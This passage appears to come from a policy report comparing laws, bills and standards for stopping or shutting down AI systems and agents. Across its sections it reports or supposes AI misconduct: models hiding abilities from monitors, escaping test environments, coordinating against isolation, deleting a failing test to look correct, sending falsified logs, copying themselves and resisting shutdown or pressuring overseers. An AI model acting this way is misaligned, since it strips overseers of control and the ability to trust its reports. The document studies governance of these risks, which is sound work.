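| South Korea, Article 60 | Any central agency requests; developer, user or provider carries out | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system and the service | In force |
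| South Korea, AI act, Article 40 | Science minister | Breach found after investigation | The breach | In force |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer, provider or state agency | Serious incident | The running system and its supply | In force |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | State authority | Risk of serious harm | Systems that predate the law | In force during the transition |
| China, 2023 measures, Articles 14 and 21 | Provider; regulator | Illegal content; refusal to correct or serious circumstances | Output; the service | In force |
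| China, 2026 measures, Articles 24 and 30 | Provider; regulator | Major security threat; refusal to correct or serious circumstances | The service | In force |
| California, Senate Bill 942 | Provider revokes; licensee stops | System can no longer mark its output | One licensee's use | In force |

In many of these rules, the firm that profits from the system decides whether the trigger has occurred. Perez counts only two risk triggers that do not depend on the firm's decision, which are imminent harm under Korean law and a finding of serious harm under Vietnam's transitional rule. Article 82 of the EU AI Act appears to be a third. Perez groups it with triggers that require a breach, but it applies when the authority finds a risk and no breach.

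None of the provisions specifies who may allow a system to restart or on what evidence, so an employer that suspended the scoring system could in principle restart it the next day.

### The voluntary standards

Some voluntary texts describe stopping more fully than the statutes do. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in item MANAGE 2.4 that organisations have mechanisms, with named responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes don't fit their intended use. This trigger is broader than almost any in the table. A scoring system that had merely become inaccurate would meet it, with no need to show a breach or an incident.

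ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not require an organisation to have any way to stop its AI systems. An annex of guidance lists a rollback plan and the ability to turn features off as matters an organisation should consider when it documents how it will handle failures.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on controllability, covers how to observe an automated system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, what resources that transfer takes, and how to test it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lacks these details, but the specification is not binding on its own.

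Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a company rulebook from 2022, requires developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version of a system and how they would turn features off. They must also state how long each takes to reach every place where the system runs. The time matters because a stop that takes six hours to reach every customer gives weaker protection than one that takes ten seconds.

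### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance, including statutes, executive orders, technical standards and company frameworks. Seven contain a binding stop rule: the EU AI Act, both Korean acts, Vietnam's law, China's 2023 and 2026 measures and California's Senate Bill 942. In Perez's reading, only the rules in the AI Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law apply to the system while it is running, while the other four apply to a service or its use.

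This result depends on the counting rules. A provision counts if it lets someone order the interruption of a system or service, or requires someone to interrupt it or make interruption possible. The count includes laws that have been enacted but do not yet apply. Perez leaves out measures against a single user, because the system keeps running for everyone else. The count also excludes general enforcement remedies and laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving.

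The total of forty depends partly on how entries are counted. It includes thirteen separate American statutes on companion chatbots, none of which has a stop rule, and about a dozen voluntary texts, which by definition could not contain a binding rule. Counting the chatbot statutes as one entry would give seven out of twenty-eight, or a quarter, instead of seven out of forty, or under a fifth.

Two of the seven are also debatable, and the total would be five without them. California's rule ends one licensee's use but leaves the system running wherever else it is licensed. Perez excludes measures against single users because they leave the system running elsewhere, and the same reasoning applies here, although a licensee may serve thousands of people. Korea's order to cease or correct a violation resembles the injunction in Texas's AI statute, which Perez does not count. Perez counts the Korean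 order because it enforces safety duties and compliance may require the firm to stop offering the system.

The figure of three, by contrast, may be too low. Perez classes a Chinese provider's duty to stop its model from generating illegal content as stopping a flow of information, but doing so also interrupts a running model. Stopping a companion chatbot's service likewise leaves its users without a running system. Counting both sets of Chinese measures would raise the figure to five. However, the AI Act is one of the three only because of the stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend, and neither applies before December 2027. Under Perez's classification, therefore, only the Korean and Vietnamese provisions apply to a running system in December 2026.

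Counting legal instruments can also give a misleading picture of a country. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions by their full set of official texts, because looking only at the best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. For example, someone who read only South Korea's AI act would miss the emergency shutdown. Prabhakar and colleagues score what the texts provide and do not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. Perez's survey has the same limit. Searching more texts may not help for every country. Perez notes that Japan's AI act contains no power to halt a system, and that in July 2026 India, the United Kingdom and Singapore had no binding AI statute.

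### A purchasing agent stopped halfway

Most of these rules assume that a system can be stopped at only one point, but an AI agent can be stopped at several. Suppose a furniture maker in Lyon uses an agent to buy materials, and the agent is switching the firm to a new supplier of table tops. It has ordered 400 oak tops for €20,000, paid a €6,000 deposit, booked a lorry for Friday and emailed the old supplier to end a standing order. It has just requested payment of the remaining €14,000 when the purchasing manager sees that the new tops are 18 millimetres thick instead of 28.

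An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program. The model produces a request, such as "pay this invoice", and the program, which holds the passwords and accounts, carries it out. Perez identifies at least six places where an agent can be stopped, and different firms usually control them. The table applies these stopping points to the furniture maker.

| Place | Usually controlled by | What the halt stops | What it leaves |
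|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New instructions | The program may still make the €14,000 payment |
| Connections to tools and accounts | Deployer | Use of the tool that someone cuts off | The program may retry or take another route, such as ordering by email |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud firm | The program on that server | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model's answers | The program runs on, with requests already sent |
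| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computing on those processors | Orders and payments already made |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment it feeds | Orders and payments already made; logs may be damaged |

In each case the order, the deposit, the lorry and the email to the old supplier remain. The halts also differ in how many people they affect. Cutting off the agent's access to the bank affects only the furniture maker, while cutting power to a data centre could stop the work of thousands of unrelated firms.

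The manager would do best to cut off the bank connection first, which may save the €14,000 and leaves the log intact. Perez points out that the program is conventional software, so revoking a password or closing an account works whatever the model produces. If the manager shuts down the server first, the payment may already be with the bank, and it could be harder to find out which emails the agent has sent. No instrument in Perez's survey sets an order for these steps or provides for stopping the system in several places at once.

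Perez also finds that no instrument in force covers the servers on which an agent runs, the processors or the power supply. None names them, but Korea's Article 60 refers generally to shutting down "the operation of intelligent information technology", which could include switching off a server. Under this wording, whoever receives the request can choose where to carry out the shutdown.

The list of six ways to intervene is incomplete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Closing that channel would have been a seventh way to intervene, because it would have stopped the agents from coordinating without shutting any of them down.

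Also, only the furniture maker knows that 18 millimetres is wrong, but it can't stop the model, which only the model provider can do. The AI Act can widen this separation between knowledge and control. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider then owes it technical help mainly with proving compliance, not with stopping the system.

The more places there are to stop an agent, the more chances an impostor has to do so. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A supplier about to lose the furniture maker's business might try the same trick. The program should therefore check who is giving the stop command rather than leave that judgment to the agent.

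Hardly any law in the comparison would require anyone to stop this agent. Buying table tops is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Korea's Article 60 requires a threat to someone's life or body, and there is none here. The purchase also involves no illegal content or humanlike chatbot. Vietnam's Article 12 would apply only if the mistake amounted to a serious incident. The furniture maker would have to rely on its contracts and on its own ability to stop the agent.

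### Why "safe state" has no clear meaning here

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term or say how to reach that state. In a chemical plant, cutting the power abruptly may cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent, so engineers specify the safe state in advance by deciding which valves close, in what order, and what the final pressure should be. It is much less clear what a safe state would be for 400 table tops.

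The agent could freeze and leave everything as it stands. The new supplier would then have the deposit, a lorry would arrive on Friday for goods the firm doesn't want, and the old supplier would stop delivering. The agent could instead undo what it has done, but it would have to keep running to send more emails and make more requests, and the new supplier may already have cut the wood. Or it could finish the purchase, which would keep the records tidy but leave the firm with 400 table tops it has no use for.

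Which of these counts as safe depends on whose losses matter. Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so one could argue that all three are safe in the Act's sense because nobody gets hurt. That reading makes the requirement easy to meet and nearly useless to the furniture maker. The same reading would give a different answer if an agent were changing a hospital's insulin supplier, because the frozen state could leave patients without medicine and finishing the order might be the only safe way to stop.

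A provider that sells the same purchasing agent to both customers can't settle this at the design stage. At most, it can let each deployer specify what the agent should complete, cancel or leave alone when someone stops it, and keep a reliable list of unfinished tasks. Among the instruments Perez surveyed, only China's 2026 measures require anyone to preserve records when a service stops, and they apply to human-like services, not purchasing agents.

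Perez proposes legal requirements that would make less depend on when a system is stopped. The law could require a delay before some actions become final, such as a hold on a transfer before settlement. It could also require firms to keep essential records where the agent can't alter them, and require every company whose cooperation is needed for a stop to follow a plan agreed before the system goes into use. A one-day hold on first payments to a new supplier would have saved the furniture maker's deposit if the manager had noticed the thickness that day. It would also delay every correct order from a new supplier, so Perez would limit such holds to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

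### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also used the AI Incident Database to examine how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. The database is a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, with 1,480 entries from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 entries to develop the method and excluded another 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each case under written rules. Perez settled their disagreements using fixed rules and personal judgement.

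In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

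Perez then considered whether somebody could have stopped the system in each of the 972 cases. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. Perez judged that in 506 of these nobody had the legal authority to stop the system, and in 126 the technology was missing. Every case in the study could have been stopped in principle.

On these figures, the gap is mainly in the law. But the pattern reverses for physical harm and for agents, where legal authority was the missing element in only 13 of 64 cases and 5 of 35 cases respectively. Those cases usually lacked the technical means to stop the system. Most of the rules in force give someone the authority to order or carry out a stop, but few require a firm to build the means. Vietnam's duty to design high-risk systems for human intervention comes closest, and the EU's stop-button requirement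 will be the most explicit once it applies. If Perez is right, firms may often have no way to obey an order to stop an agent.

Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop, which affects these numbers. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez applies the rule consistently and records no stop, because nobody interrupted the harm itself, but many readers would say that the mall had stopped its robots. The database also collects harms, so a stop that prevented one is less likely to appear in it.

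"Available but not used" was hard to distinguish from "possible but absent". If a company could have switched off its own system but nobody could compel it to, either label is defensible. The two models' labels differed on this point in 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule applied, Perez chose "available but not used", which works against the study's thesis. But Perez codes a prominent example, COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, as a case of missing authority. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had the authority to forbid the tool's use in sentencing when it considered the question in 2016, but allowed it with cautions.

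The rule on deepfakes matters most. Perez decided in advance to classify harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing are a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Leaving those 249 out would reduce the legal share from 80 to 67 per cent. Counting them as technical gaps instead, because nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, would reduce it to 41 per cent, and the main finding would no longer hold. Perez reports a milder test, which reverses only the 78 cases that the rule settled after the models had disagreed and gives a legal share of 68 to 77 per cent.

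The reversal for agents does not depend on deepfakes, but it rests on few cases and on how autonomous the models judged each system to be, which was their least reliable classification. Perez did not register this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory. In the incidents, people also stopped agents more often than other systems, in 32 per cent of cases against 18 per cent for systems with no autonomy. This could be because people are more cautious about autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous.

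"Agent" in this study includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agents that lacked the technology to stop, 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. Only 6 were software agents like the furniture maker's.

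## Shutdown duties for the most capable models

Stopping one firm's purchasing agent leaves the underlying model running for every other customer. If the fault is in the model, for instance because it has learned to hide its actions from the people monitoring it, someone must be able to restrict or shut down the model itself. The halt orders available in South Korea, Vietnam and China apply to AI systems and services in general, while the EU has a power aimed at general-purpose models. California and New York have laws that require developers to report serious incidents, and politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London have proposed going further.

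### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply with the request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

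Under point (b) of the article, the Commission can demand safety measures only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated" concern about a systemic risk. Point (c) has more severe consequences but a surprisingly lower bar, since the Commission only has to find the step "necessary and appropriate". If a filter could have dealt with the danger, a provider would argue in court that withdrawing the model was unnecessary.

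Article 93 was written for cases that allow time for discussion, not for emergencies. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to give its views, though the Commission can act sooner when public safety is at risk.

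The power is also limited to the EU market. A provider that withdraws a model there can keep running it for customers in Texas, and doesn't have to delete it or stop training its successor. If the model had copied itself onto servers outside the EU, withdrawal would not affect those copies.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice deals with loss of control more directly. Appendix 1.4 lists it among four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it must first take suitable measures, such as keeping the model off the market or restricting, withdrawing or recalling it.

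The signatory makes that judgement itself, using criteria it has set in advance, so the Code gives little protection against a developer that is dishonest about its own tests. However, the AI Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. If a signatory recorded an unacceptable risk of losing control under the Code and released the model anyway, it would give the Commission much of the evidence for a case.

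### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The aim, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, is to track severe events and deal with them promptly. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

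The authority that receives the report gains no power to stop the model. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill provides for a civil penalty that the attorney general enforces, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. A large developer can also face the penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework to suspend a model in certain circumstances and then leaves it running, the attorney general could sue, but only after the event and only because of that promise.

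The definition of an incident is fairly narrow, since loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself to an outside server without hurting anyone, the event might not be reportable unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. That gives officials a better chance of warning others in time, but they too get no power to order a shutdown.

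The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor may find that a shutdown procedure doesn't work, but can't order anyone to use one. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump hinted in September, before the accord was signed, that a technical means of stopping AI systems already existed, saying "we always have something to stop them".

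### "Full shutdown" in California's vetoed bill

California came close to imposing a shutdown duty in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as ending the model's training and ending the operation of the model and all its modified versions wherever the developer controlled them.

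The bill's shutdown duty was unusual in covering training, since most laws on stopping a system assume it is already in use. A model can be dangerous before release if it has access to the developer's network. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

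In the final wording, the word "controlled" made a developer responsible only for copies under its own control. An earlier draft had defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives on any machine in a person's custody or control, which alarmed developers who publish their models for others to download.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, so it would cover a large model doing harmless work but not a small, specialised one doing dangerous work. The same objection applies to later bills that use cost thresholds, including the main one in Congress.

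### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. The bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, so its coverage could change as prices do. If cloud prices halved, the computing power for a model that had cost $150 million would be worth $75 million, and the model might fall outside the bill despite being no safer. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, which could correct the problem but would also let the Secretary change which systems the bill covers.

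A firm would be covered only if it operated such a system, made it available to others through a hosted service, programming interface or similar mechanism, and, together with its affiliates, had earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Revenue from other business doesn't count, so a carmaker with sales of $50 billion that earned $100 million from its model would be exempt. A laboratory that built a very capable model but used it only for its own research would also be exempt.

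Covered firms would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These duties would start only once the Secretary had issued a rule imposing them.

The sponsors' summary goes somewhat further than the bill itself. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes both a duty to be able to throttle a model and a graduated framework for responding to incidents. Under the bill, the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring such a framework, with steps such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

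### What would count as an incident

The government could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of them outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
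- the model's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the incident involving unintended conduct has a threshold for harm. The others deliberately have none, which is defensible because waiting for ten deaths would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. But read literally, the definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work appear correct, since nobody intended it to pursue that goal. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but it introduces them with "including", so they don't limit the definition.

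The bill also does not clearly cover its sponsors' own examples. They cite OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing, which the bill excludes. The government could answer that testing must take place in a controlled environment, and that control ended when the model escaped. The government has the better argument, but a firm facing a shutdown would certainly contest it.

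The sponsors' second example is the advanced hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led the Commerce Department to use an export law against the models in June 2026. Hacking ability alone is not a covered incident. If the models did what their users asked and hid nothing, the Secretary could use the new power only after someone's misuse led to conduct that met one of the four definitions.

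### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The firm would then have to respond in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm its compliance. The Secretary would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means, and report to Congress.

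If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the firm has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays off while the firm waits for an answer. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the request counts as refused if no answer comes. The firm may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for an order, and no test for allowing the model to restart.

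Firms that broke the bill's general duties would face fines of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. For a firm that just met the $500 million revenue threshold, the higher fine would be almost fifteen times its average daily revenue from the technology. A firm that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from it would take in more each day than the maximum fine. Firms must get notice and a chance for a hearing before they are fined, so the fines would come too late to force a quick shutdown. A court order might work faster, and the bill lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General to seek one.

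One exception could weaken the duty. A breach caused by a "technical defect" is not a violation if the firm corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism that fails arguably has a technical defect. The exception makes sense when a routine test reveals the failure, but on its face it also applies when the firm discovers the failure only after the government orders a shutdown.

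The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu, Moran or anyone else in the new Congress could reintroduce the same text, but it would get a new number and have to start the legislative process again. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points to two competing bills, one in the Senate and one in the House from Representative Thomas Kean.

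### California's second attempt

In September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including ways to ensure that companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. The experts included the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

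The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on 18 November. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop containment protocols for shutting down their models, and someone would have to verify that these worked. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

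The report recommends requiring independent testing during training and development as well as after release. Unlike H.R. 9917, this would cover a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal research. The recommendations would take effect only if the legislature passed a statute, which would have to define an emergency and name the official who declares one. A federal law overriding state AI rules, such as the one Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in draft in June, could then block that statute.

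### The British amendment

In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven other MPs from several parties proposed a new clause for the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys.

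The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system had been compromised, that AI had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The power would have applied whether or not the AI had acted autonomously, so it would also have covered a criminal gang using a model that followed its instructions.

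The clause was more practical than the American bill in several ways. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and practise emergency shutdowns. Before restarting, they would also have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat, which neither H.R. 9917 nor most stop rules in force require. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials had themselves closed premises or switched off systems, the High Court could have cancelled the measures and awarded compensation.

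The clause didn't become part of the bill. On 16 June, MPs debating the bill also voted down a proposal for a national strategy on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Peers then took up both concerns. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 26 August, includes a proposal to add AI products to the digital services that the bill regulates. Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reported that by early September peers were also asking for an emergency shutdown power.

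The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying a BBC report). On 19 October it tabled its own amendment, meant to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the amendment as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A government with such inspection powers may find that a model is dangerous but still lack the power to shut it down domestically.

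The bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the Commons' response on 7 December. The government opposes a shutdown power, so one is unlikely to enter the bill at this stage.

### The case for a public power

The developer is usually best placed to stop its model, so a public power to do so matters mainly when the developer won't or can't. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes four ways this could happen. The developer may hold back for commercial or legal reasons, it may have lost the technical ability to intervene, the model may have used the firm's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may be unable to agree quickly enough that they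 have lost control. The paper adds that a capable model trying to stay in operation could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people responsible.

Commercial reluctance to shut down a model is a serious problem by itself. A firm that earns $10 billion a year from a model loses about $27 million for each day it is off, and may also have to compensate customers. The firm bears these costs alone, while the harm from leaving the model on may fall mostly on strangers. Voluntary shutdown is least reliable when the evidence is uncertain, which is usually the case early on.

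Supporters also argue that the government will act anyway, so it should do so under rules written for the purpose. The Commerce Department has already used an export law to stop two models, an approach Lieu's office calls awkward. A dedicated statute would at least specify who decides, what they must find first, and what appeal is available.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that developers that can reliably stop their agents will win customers in riskier fields, much as good brakes let a car go faster. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build the stop capability even without a law. His argument doesn't show that an official should be able to use that capability.

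Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result also does not show that voters would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security with control of that capability.

### Vague triggers and political abuse

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may shut a model down, what the order would stop and when it is justified. The article appeared in October, when the American bill was already public. The bill is quite clear about who decides, but it does much less to settle when a shutdown is justified, because almost any frontier model will at some point pursue a goal that nobody intended.

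The vagueness makes abuse easier. An administration in a dispute with a developer could cite minor misbehaviour by the developer's model and order a shutdown. Proportionality should rule out an extreme response to a trivial fault, but the Secretary who found that an incident had occurred and issued the order would also decide whether to reconsider it. The two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. A court could overturn the order later, but by then customers might have moved to a competitor.

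Better drafting would deal with much of this. Congress could limit the loss-of-control definition to the serious examples already in the bill, or let an order lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. Britain's NC12 had a narrower trigger and allowed for possible compensation, which would discourage a minister from acting on a weak case. But the trigger required a network or information system to have been compromised already, so a minister could not have used NC12 against a model that had merely been caught hiding its abilities.

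Forged stop commands are already a risk for a single agent, and attackers have more reason to forge one when it can cut off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all use. NC12's secure communication line would help prevent this, as would requiring two people at the firm to confirm an order before carrying it out. Confirmation would take a few minutes, a delay that could matter a lot in a fast cyberattack but little if the harm builds up over days.

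### Disruption from the shutdown itself

In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that a mandatory kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. They trace the idea to science fiction in which an AI takes down air traffic control and the electricity grid. If essential services come to depend on a model, shutting it down could disrupt them. A hospital that uses the model to schedule operations and check prescriptions would lose both functions at once, possibly while already dealing with the emergency that prompted the order.

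The usual reply is that an order need not shut down everything. Feldgoise and colleagues note that each stopping point allows narrow or broad action, and they recommend the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. If a thief is using a stolen account, that means cutting off the account, but if an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several firms may need to take broader measures at once.

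H.R. 9917 follows this approach only partly. When writing the rules on firms' technical capabilities, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty, an omission Congress could fix with one sentence. That section requires action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which concerns the danger from the model rather than the damage from losing it.

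NC12 would have carried a greater risk of disruption because it allowed a minister to close an entire data centre, which would also have affected unrelated customers. The minister could have ordered only the AI system to be shut down, but the clause didn't require trying that first.

### Whether anyone could carry out the order

The British government's objection is partly right. Most of the leading models run on servers abroad, and a minister in London can't shut those down. Hale (2026) made the point more bluntly in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, with the headline that superintelligences created in the United States would still steamroll Britain. But a domestic power could still protect domestic systems. For example, a minister could use it to shut down an agent in a Manchester data centre that was attacking the water supply, even if other copies were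 running in Virginia. The objection shows that the power would be incomplete, and it is similarly described as half a solution in Kelly's headline.

A shutdown order may be hard to carry out even in the country that issues it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. They would first have to find the system, which could be in many smaller and less visible places because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Cutting grid power might not stop it either, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. If no private firm would act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

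Earlier measures can fail too. Revoking an agent's passwords doesn't help if it has created accounts that nobody knows about. Shutting down the developer's copy leaves copies running on other firms' machines. Cutting the agent off from the network requires many private companies to cooperate, and one missed connection may keep it online.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends its owner falsified logs. H.R. 9917 would give the government little help here. The firm that runs the agent probably earns too little to be covered. The developer does earn enough, but it can't shut the agent down because it controls neither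 the adapted agent nor the hardware.

Colgan and colleagues draw on such cases to criticize current proposals. They argue that politicians have concentrated on who should decide to stop a system and paid too little attention to how anyone would do it. This is a good argument for keeping an inventory of where frontier models run and holding regular drills of the kind NC12 would have required. Some agents may be able to copy themselves to new machines faster than anyone could issue an order, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to stop such agents.

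### A copy on the customer's own servers

Open-weight models are the hardest case for all of these rules because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Suppose a developer trains one with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power worth $150 million. A shipping company downloads the model, installs it on its own servers and builds an agent to plan container movements. The agent starts to ignore instructions to stop and copies itself to other machines on the company's network.

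Under Article 93, the Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model. The developer would take down the download page, but the company's copy would keep running. A recall is no easier to apply, because the AI Act defines recall only for AI *systems* and doesn't specify what it means for a model whose provider has no connection to the copies. A national authority could still act against the company's agent as a system, under the ordinary procedure for systems that present a risk.

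SB 1047's shutdown duty would not have applied to the copy, because the developer didn't control it. H.R. 9917 might not cover the developer. Offering a file for download is arguably not a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a developer that gives its model away may never earn $500 million from it. The bill doesn't cover the shipping company, because the company uses the model only for its own business.

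If the developer also sells access to the same model online, it could be a covered entity and would then have to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". This phrase could mean only the copies on the developer's own servers, or it could mean every copy. No developer of an open-weight model could promise to stop every copy, so the broader reading would in practice make publishing the weights unlawful. The bill directs the Secretary to consider how firms make weights available when revising the definitions, but does not specify which way this should count. An agency rule could therefore determine whether developers can lawfully publish the weights of such models in the United States.

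| Text | Developer that published the weights | Company running the copy | Effect on the copy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Covered | Not covered unless it becomes the provider of a modified model | None, though new downloads may end | Applicable |
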